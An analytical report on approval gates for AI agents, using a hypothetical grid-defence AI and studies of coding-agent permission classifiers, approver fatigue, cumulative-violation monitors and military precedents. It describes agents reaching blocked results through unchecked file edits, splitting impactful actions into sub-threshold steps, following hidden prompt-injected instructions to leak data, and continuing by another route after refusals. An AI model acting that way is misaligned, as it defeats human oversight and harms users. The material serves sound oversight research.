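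An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the resulting unsafe actions. Part of the reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Agents often used such edits to get the same result when the usual command wasn't available. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine.

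Ji and colleagues attributed the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to a different workload. They also ran their test four months before Anthropic announced its improvements. Still, their requests are closer to a guardian AI's mandate than ordinary coding is, because an instruction to prevent catastrophes also has a clear aim and a vague scope.

### Observing effects before deciding

The wording of a command may not reveal its impact. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, described a routine command that deletes a project's old build files and rebuilds the software. In one project, it deletes only files that the next build will replace, but in another, a different configuration file makes the same command delete the source code and its history.

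The Caper system saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace and then runs the agent's command there. A separate model receives a short report of what the command changed, which sensitive files it read and what it tried to send out. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a seemingly ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With no approval system, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode and 7.8% under Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so Anthropic's own version may perform differently.

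They also asked the model to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, without running anything. Only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks then ended in harm, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it couldn't be sure they were harmless. This is a problem for the grid AI, since nobody can black out a region as a trial and then restore a snapshot. Engineers can simulate the cut, but a simulation is also a prediction. Unless it were much more reliable than this model's predictions, the gate would either send people many needless questions or need a higher threshold.

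### Small actions that add up

Even an accurate estimator can miss the combined impact of a series of actions. Suppose the region in the grid example has five districts, and cutting off each one has an impact of 80. Each cut is below the threshold of 100, so the AI can make all five without asking. Together they have an impact of 400, the same as the regional cut that needs approval. The AI may be responding to five alarms, one after another, without trying to get around the gate.

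The stepwise inaction baseline contributes to this problem because it measures the second cut against a grid in which the first district has already lost power. A gate with a fixed threshold then checks each cut separately, without adding the impact of earlier cuts. An impact penalty with the same baseline still counts the full impact, because the AI loses 80λ for each cut and 400λ in total, the same as for the regional cut.

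A cumulative budget corrects this by adding the proposed action's impact to the total so far and comparing the sum with the threshold. The first cut brings the total to 80 and goes ahead. The second would bring it to 160, so the AI has to ask for approval.

Designers would have to decide when, if ever, the total resets. If it resets every day, the AI can cut off a district a day without asking. If it never resets, isolating a substation ten times, at 10 each, uses up the budget, and the AI must then ask before every action that has any impact. Adding up separate estimates can also understate the combined effect. If the second district contains the backup supply for a hospital in the first, cutting off both has a greater impact than the total of 160.

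Several AIs can also divide an impact between them. Stuart Armstrong described two AIs that would each carry out a task if the other didn't. Each calculates that its work changes almost nothing, since the other would have done it anyway, so neither would use much of its budget. A shared budget would need to measure their joint impact against a baseline in which neither acts.

Another approach is to judge a whole plan before it starts. If the AI submits the five cuts together, the estimator can add them up and send the operator a single proposal. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, although a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. An AI responding to an attack may not consider the fifth cut until it has seen the result of the fourth,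 so the gate would still need a running total for anything outside the approved plan.

Claude Code's classifier already reviews some actions as a group. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and when an agent delegates work to a second agent, it reviews all of the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results. Those actions have already happened, so the classifier can only attach a warning.

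### Approving a consequence

Sometimes a series of harmless steps breaks a rule without producing a large total impact to detect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

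The researchers called this a cumulative violation, in contrast to a local one, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, which is evident from the request itself. To detect cumulative violations, they built a monitor that records what the agent actually does and where each file came from. The central rule is:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

Here $z'$ is a new file, $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the files the agent read to make it, and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the set of sources that file $z$ derives from. The new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. Before an important action, the monitor compares the action's combined effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

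The monitor also supplies the evidence for an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a statement of what the action would do, given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the approver reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement links to the recorded events so that the approver can check it. Hossain and colleagues describe this as organizing approval around consequences instead of individual calls.

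They tested the screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Different groups of 20 saw different screens:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, original restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
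| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact details of the action and then the restriction and the history. The last two screens, the log and the ledger, arranged the same facts differently. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

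The monitor produced clearer results when it blocked actions by itself. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models through tasks in which an attacker tried to mislead them. Without the monitor, the models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the monitor blocked every violation and every unknown, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate runs. In a separate test, the monitor detected 86.2% of cumulative violations, but only 20% when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. It detected 63.8% with partial records.

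This method could help a guardian's approver see what a request would complete. However, the monitor checks for breaches of a restriction the user has already stated, and it tracks where things came from, not the size of their effects. To catch the five district cuts, it would also need a running count of the people without power and a limit on that count.

### Can an AI learn which changes matter?

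An estimator needs a way to tell which changes are worth asking about. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an agent could learn from people's judgements to predict which changes they would call problematic, with no separate definition of impact. The agent would use the size of a change as one clue among others. If 1% of big changes are important, an agent that can recognize big changes should predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. An agent that predicts badly would be unsure about many changes, and its designers could make it act cautiously whenever it was unsure.

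Christiano thought learning was more promising than working things out by hand because it had a better record and would fit more easily into existing systems. He also doubted that low impact had a clean theoretical definition.

Yudkowsky replied that people can do only a limited number of checks. In his example, ten checkers can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 checks in all. If the AI ranks a catastrophic action 1,000th on its list of things that might be wrong, nobody will look at it. He expected any flag sensitive enough to catch the disasters to produce a huge number of false alarms, because the AI wouldn't have the knowledge to tell disasters from harmless actions.

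He also worried that the AI might learn some odd substitute for importance that matched people's answers during training but failed when the AI gained new abilities. A planner searching for ways to avoid the flag would tend to find such failures, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If designers understood what low impact consisted of, they could be more confident that the measure would still work in new situations.

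Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano accepted that designers should think about what measure an agent would learn and how it would generalize. He thought the main danger was moving from a weak agent with poor plans to a smarter one whose plans might be optimized to look low-impact. Yudkowsky said he would worry much less if a simple, trainable concept covered everything an AI shouldn't do and still allowed necessary large actions.

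Experience with coding agents gives each side some support. Yan's language model labelled tools far more accurately than keyword rules did, as Christiano would expect. The improvements to auto mode also worked on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those the classifier had previously missed. But the kind of classifier that missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's sample missed most of the unsafe actions when Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous. Yudkowsky worried about a larger change, in which the AI making the plans becomes much more capable than it was during training.

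Designers can rely less on a learned estimator by adding fixed rules for the worst cases. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending private data to outsiders, even if the user asks. The grid operator could similarly require approval before the AI cuts off a second district, whatever the estimated impact. Such a rule would stop the series of five cuts, but the operator has to foresee the danger to write it.

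## Do people examine what they approve?

An approval request protects people only if the approver reads it. Anthropic tested whether approvers do and published the results in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

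The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
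| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person would have added little as a second check on the classifier. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only about 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the missed ones were also harder for people to recognize.

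These figures come from the company that sells Claude Code, which published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more closely when their own files are at risk. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

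Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, but they chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a guardian's approver would mostly face decisions of that kind.

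In the grid example, an approver as inattentive as these testers could do worse than a coin toss. Suppose again that the AI puts the probability of an attack at 0.8 when it is really 0.3, so its proposal to cut off the region has an expected value of −150. An approver who refuses 13.6% of the unjustified cuts and none of the justified ones raises this to about −89. At the late-session rate of 5%, the value is about −128. Deciding by coin toss gives −55, and an approver who was always right would give 298. A trained grid operator would probably do better than a paid tester, but if they don't, requiring their approval adds little.

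### What an approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its individual requests. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, perfect reviewers would approve 99.9% of them all. To find out whether users examine requests or approve them out of habit, someone has to know which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment, or check afterwards which approvals were justified.

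Medical researchers have studied for years how doctors respond to software warnings. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) also assessed whether the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode just over half of the alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined appropriate, ranging from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for advice about patients' kidney function.

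The overall override rate therefore combined warnings that doctors were usually right to ignore with others they should usually have heeded. An organization that runs an authorization gate could audit its approvals by type of request. It could then narrow the types that people are right to approve with little scrutiny, and find out why they give the other types so little scrutiny. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a doctor who overrides an alert is defending their own decision, while an approver is judging the AI's decision and may know less about the reasons for it.

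The 39% rejection rate that Anthropic reported for plans may reflect closer attention, since a plan arrives while the user is thinking about the task as a whole. But a plan also contains more to object to. If people object to 3% of individual steps, and their objections are independent, the chance that they object to something in a plan of 16 steps is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

If people examined each step of such a plan as carefully as they examine a single request, they would therefore reject 39% of plans. The two rates show that people are willing to refuse an agent, but they don't measure how many dangerous plans were approved. An experimenter could find out by slipping a dangerous step into a plan, as Anthropic did with single requests.

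### Approvers at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. Accounts of real work are less exact, but they show what people do on their own projects.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third of them said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Another said that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would ship the code without reading any of it, as long as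 it worked when he tested it.

About 77% of respondents also said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they did so when the request was unexpected. This is encouraging for a gate that requires approval only for high-impact actions. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous requests they saw. Both findings could hold if people slow down when they notice danger but often miss it because they have already stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues also relied on self-reports, which may overstate how careful people are.

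Many users switch approval requests off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that might lead to harm. The researchers judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the action would do (some reports involved both).

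Fatigue therefore led people to go without an approval gate more often than it led them to approve a bad request at one. For example, one user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Public reports can't measure how often review succeeds, because people seldom post on forums about dangerous commands they refused. Problems with review were also not the most common cause. Zhong and colleagues traced 168 reports partly to the model's own errors and 218 to faults in the software that ran its commands.

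Many Claude Code users switch off approval requests, according to Anthropic's figures. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as allowing any program written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that such permissions tend only to grow, because people click "always allow" during one task and no product has a systematic way to narrow the permission afterwards.

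*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an automated system not only tires people but also erodes the abilities that supervision needs. It draws on decades of research into automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most. An operator who has spent years approving the grid AI's switching decisions may no longer be able to tell a good one from a bad one.

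Mitchell and colleagues also describe how supervising an agent discourages careful thought. Users must keep track of its plan, its tools and what it has already done while trying to finish their own work. When most decisions are routine, people judge them quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to deliberate reasoning when an unusual one arrives. They are also more likely to agree with the system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

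Training may also reinforce poor oversight. If developers treat approvals as evidence of what people want, an agent can learn from clicks that nobody thought about. Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues likewise advised against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper rather than running an experiment, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. No one has yet measured how quickly people who approve AI agents' actions lose their skills.

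### An attention budget

Approvers who read carefully can still run out of time. In Yudkowsky's example, ten checkers can together do 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day, so they would never reach a fatal effect that the AI ranked 1,000th.

Adding checkers solves this slowly. Each one covers 44 effects, only 4 of them in detail, so it takes 23 checkers to give the 1,000th effect a quick look, and 250 to reach it with detailed checks alone. If a quick look works no better than the reading of Anthropic's testers, a fatal effect ranked 300th still has an 86% chance of getting through. Improving the ranking would help much more, because the original ten checkers would study that effect in detail if the AI placed it in the top 40. But the ranking comes from the AI whose judgement is in doubt. Arbital lists deciding what to ask first as a standard difficulty in having an advanced AI consult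 its user.

At an authorization gate, a shortage of checkers creates a queue, because each action above the threshold waits until someone answers. If 1,000 requests arrive each day and the checkers can handle 440, the queue grows by 560 a day and reaches 2,800 after five days. The organization can hire more people, raise the threshold or let its checkers work faster. Working faster is the easiest option, and it still leaves a record that a person approved every action.

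### Asking less often

Sending people fewer requests could reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If fatigue caused the whole fall to 5%, keeping every approver fresh would bring refusals back up to 17%, and about five out of six dangerous commands would still get through. Rotating approvers, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend along with training people to recognize their own fatigue, has the same limit.

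Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant allows a more direct test. Besides the people who decided on every action and those who wrote rules first, a third group decided only on the 10 actions that a model had referred to them, including all 7 overreaching ones.

| Design | Participants | Average number of requests | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions carried out |
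|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Write rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 didn't make people more likely to refuse the bad ones. They did spend longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of 8, though this may be because most of the actions the model referred to them were hard to judge. The session was too short to cause much fatigue, so Yan's results don't rule out a benefit over a working day. But they suggest that removing the easy requests isn't enough to make people examine the difficult ones.

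Participants who wrote rules approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often than the other groups did. Of the rule-writers who were asked, 74% let the assistant read private messages, compared with 35% of the participants who decided on every action. Yan couldn't establish why. People whose rules already blocked an action never saw a request for it, so those who did may have been more permissive. Writing rules may also have made people feel protected. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to how well an approval gate works.

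These results favour removing requests that don't need a person over spreading the same requests among more people. A classifier can do this by allowing safe actions and blocking plainly dangerous ones. However, the approver then sees only the cases that the classifier could not clearly sort, and must judge them with less practice at ordinary ones.

### Plans, sandboxes and staged changes

The evidence for approving whole plans is weaker than the 39% rejection rate implies. A whole plan gives people more to object to, and an agent that meets an obstacle may depart from the plan they approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. An approver who does this may stop watching once the work starts.

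People also seem to dislike leaving everything to one decision. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result, because an early error can spoil every later step. This suggests asking people to approve the plan first and then again at the few points where the work could go badly wrong, though the preference doesn't show that they would catch an error.

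A sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and connections, lets it work there without asking. This saves the user's attention as long as the boundary fits the task. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes blocking legitimate work, such as running tests or building a program. The software then prompted the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated prompts pushed people to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, since an agent can delete the project it has permission to edit.

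Zhong and colleagues designed an alternative called YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a temporary state until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command changed and go back to an earlier state. The user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops the agent and asks the user before it opens something like a private key. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and they stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

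YoloFS resembles the Caper system, except that a person makes the final decision instead of a model. This uses the person's attention well, because they see the actual changes and need to approve in advance only actions that can't be reversed. They must still notice any harmful change in the final list, though, and the harmful changes that reach them are the ones the agent thought were fine. For the grid AI, staging could remove requests to draft plans or edit control software, but not the request to cut off a region.

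### Clearer requests

Clearer requests have the best experimental support. Compared with a short description, the Cumulative Consent Ledger more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved, with little reduction in approvals of legitimate ones. Reports of real incidents also support clearer requests. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent asking to run a setup script, where even a careful reading of the command wouldn't reveal the script's code.

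More detail can also make people less likely to examine what they approve. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, tiredness or its length. Yet 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. The researchers concluded that products should make the important parts easier to find, for instance by stating whether an action can be undone and how.

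They also reported a problem with refusals. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still doing what he had tried to forbid. The researchers suggest letting the approver choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. Otherwise, if the approver at the grid refused to let the AI cut off a region, the AI could still propose cutting off the region's districts one by one.

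A good request to the grid operator would fit on one screen. It would give the number of homes and hospitals that would lose power, how long reconnecting them would take, what the AI expects to happen if it does nothing, and which sensors its estimate relies on. Seeing the sensors listed would remind the operator that a contractor replaced some of them that morning.

### Planted test cases

An organization can test whether its approvers are paying attention by planting harmless fakes among the real requests, as Anthropic did once with each tester. Planted cases may also improve attention, because approvers who know that some requests are bad have a reason to look for them. The experiments are consistent with this. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and approved 86% of these commands. Yan's participants, who decided on every action, saw 7 overreaching actions among 18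 and approved 40% of the overreaching ones. In the ledger study, half the requests were unsafe, and people approved 55% of those even with the shortest description.

But these studies differed in much more than the share of bad requests. Anthropic's testers had to read shell commands, while Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language. Some of Yan's overreaching actions, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, were mild enough that a person might reasonably want them. A proper test would vary only the number of planted cases and count how many real dangers the approvers caught.

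Planted cases are more certain to work as a measurement. An approver who answers 100 requests a day, with 1 in 50 planted, faces 20 tests in ten working days. If they catch 10, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish them from someone who misses six out of seven. The organization could then move people who have stopped reading to other work, or redesign requests that nobody understands. However, the tests cover only the dangers somebody thought to invent, and an approver may learn to recognize the fakes.

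A guardian AI might request something as drastic as a regional blackout only once every several years, so if its approvers were tested regularly, nearly every such request they saw would be a test. The tests would give them the practice that Bainbridge warned they would lose. Some test requests would need to deserve approval, because otherwise an approver could pass every test by refusing everything.

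## What happens when there is no time to ask?

An approver who studies a request carefully takes longer to answer, and during an attack the damage grows while the AI waits. Designers can weigh the harm from waiting against the harm the approver prevents by refusing bad proposals.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a real attack on the grid does 20 units of damage for each minute before the AI cuts off the region. The AI puts the probability of an attack at 0.8, and this time the estimate is accurate. The approver refuses a share $q$ of the false alarms and never refuses a justified cut. For brevity, the calculation leaves out the value of isolating a substation, so a refused cut has a value of zero.

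Cutting off the region at once has an expected value of 600. Asking first adds $120q$, because a fifth of the proposals are false alarms and refusing one saves 600. But the attack is real in the other four fifths, so each minute of waiting costs 16 on average. If the answer takes $t$ minutes, asking is worth

$$600 + 120q - 16t$$

This is more than 600 only if $t < 7.5q$. A perfect approver therefore has seven and a half minutes to answer before asking does more harm than good. An approver who catches 13.6% of false alarms, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, has about one minute.

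Hurrying the approver can remove most of the benefit of asking. An approver who answers in a minute and catches 13.6% of false alarms adds only about 0.3 units, while one who takes five minutes and catches 90% adds 28. Wrongly refusing even 1% of the justified cuts also loses about 7 units, roughly the same as 27 seconds of waiting.

The AI can gain time by taking a smaller step first. Isolating a substation is below the approval threshold, so the AI can do it while it waits for an answer. If this slows the loss to 5 units a minute, the average loss from waiting is only 4 units a minute, and asking is worthwhile when $t < 30q$. A perfect approver then has half an hour to answer, and the inattentive one has about four minutes.

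The limit also depends on how likely an attack really is. If $p$ is the true probability, $c$ is the loss per minute and $L$ is the harm done by an unjustified cut, asking beats acting at once when

$$t < \frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,c}\,q$$

With $L$ at 600 and $c$ at 20, this gives the following limits:

| True probability of attack | Limit for a perfect approver | Limit for one who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
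| 0.95 | 1.6 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 0.8 | 7.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 0.3 | 70 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

An AI that overestimates the probability of an attack will underestimate how long it can wait. If it puts the probability at 0.8 when it is actually 0.3, it gives a perfect approver 7.5 minutes when 70 would be justified. If the AI sets its own deadline, the same error leads it to propose a bad action and to rush the review. Designers could avoid this by fixing a deadline for each kind of action in advance.

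A constant loss per minute is a simplification. A hostile program might do almost no damage for an hour while it spreads, and then shut everything down at once. The AI could wait for most of that hour with little harm, but an answer that came a minute too late would be useless.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Missile-defence crews have long had to work within limits like these. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and allied forces used the Patriot, a system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance.

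Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. But the batteries, which had not been assigned to defend against aircraft, also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. They had mistaken one aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar and the other for a ballistic missile.

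Two of the eleven Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a Patriot shot one down only about once in 20,000 flights. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements. The grid AI faces similar odds because it constantly monitors for attacks, which almost never happen.

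The Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had worked very poorly, as it had in training exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the crews had learned to trust the software. An Army briefing also reported the kind of loss of practice that Bainbridge described. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

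The Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require an automatic procedure, but the Army used it in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, even though it expected future conflicts to be more demanding. Its public summary includes no estimate of how many missiles might get past a slower crew. More control would have helped only alongside the other repairs, because an operator whose only information is the same faulty identification the software used has little reason to overrule the software.

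### Human judgement over weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

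Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances, including how much time there is to act. A commander can therefore exercise the required judgement before the fighting starts, when deciding where to switch a weapon on and against which targets.

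The directive normally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. To allow a fast response, it exempts systems that protect crewed vehicles, ships and bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. The operator can stop such a system but does not have to approve each interception.

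These rules may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor, and says the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

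Monitoring gives less protection than approval when events move fast, because whoever is monitoring has to think and object before the action is over. Requiring approval holds the action until someone has thought about it.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

In May 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower authorized certain military commanders to use nuclear weapons without a further order from him. They could do so only when there was clearly no time for the president, or someone entitled to act in his place, to decide. The government kept the arrangement secret for decades.

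Commanders had advance authority because a surprise attack might kill the president or cut him off from his forces. If the commanders could do nothing without his word, an enemy could prevent a response by attacking him first. Advance authority removed that weakness but created another. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Communications could fail at either end, even if the enemy had done nothing to disrupt them.

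The commander also had to judge for himself whether there was time to ask. A guardian AI with similar authority would have the same discretion. However, a nuclear strike is a poor model for most of its actions because nobody can reverse a strike.

### If nobody answers

Designers can handle an unanswered request in several ways. The AI can treat silence as a refusal or, after a set time, as permission. It can act under a pre-authorization, which is advance approval for specified actions under specified conditions. Or it can take a temporary measure at once and seek ratification, in which the approver decides afterwards whether to keep it. In the grid example, who is harmed by a mistake depends on the design.

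| Design | Who suffers if the attack is real | Who suffers if it is a false alarm | Who should answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if nobody answers | Everyone the attack harms | Nobody | Whoever left the approver's post empty |
| Proceed if nobody answers | Everyone harmed before the time runs out | The region, which loses power | Whoever chose the time limit |
| Pre-authorization | Everyone harmed, if the conditions fail to cover the attack | The region, if the conditions are too loose | Whoever wrote the conditions |
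| Temporary measure with ratification | Everyone harmed, if the measure is too weak or ends too early | The region, for a short time | Whoever granted the temporary power, then the approver |

The better default depends on how reliable the AI is. With no approver and no loss from waiting, the regional cut has an expected value of $1500p - 600$, where $p$ is the true probability of an attack. This is positive when $p$ is above 0.4. If $p$ is 0.8, as the AI estimates, refusing by default gives up an expected 600, but if $p$ is 0.3, proceeding by default loses an expected 150.

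Silence can change these odds, because an attacker may have caused it. If the AI refuses by default, a saboteur can protect an attack by jamming the operator's telephone. If it proceeds by default, a saboteur can fake an attack and jam the telephone to trick the AI into causing a blackout. The Unified Policy Architecture, the design for company agents described earlier, cancels or holds an action when nobody answers, which is sensible for blocking a bank account because that can usually wait until morning.

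Before relying on any default, the AI can ask someone else. If three operators are on call and each has a 90% chance of answering within two minutes, the chance that none of them does is 1 in 1,000. This holds only if their failures to answer are independent, and an attack that takes down the telephone network would make all three unreachable.

The US defence department uses escalation in a much slower setting. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on getting anti-drone equipment to troops faster. If an official has not answered a request for approval after 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment, and the memo allows time-limited approvals when tests suggest the risk is manageable. It does not change the rules on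 when troops may use the equipment. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had issued a corrected copy of the memo by 10 November, so some details may differ.

Pre-authorization lets people deliberate beforehand. The grid's operators could spend weeks deciding when the AI may cut off a region, consult the hospitals, and rehearse the result. But they have to describe a situation they haven't yet seen. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank, or whether the commander is responsible if the drones hit the wrong targets.

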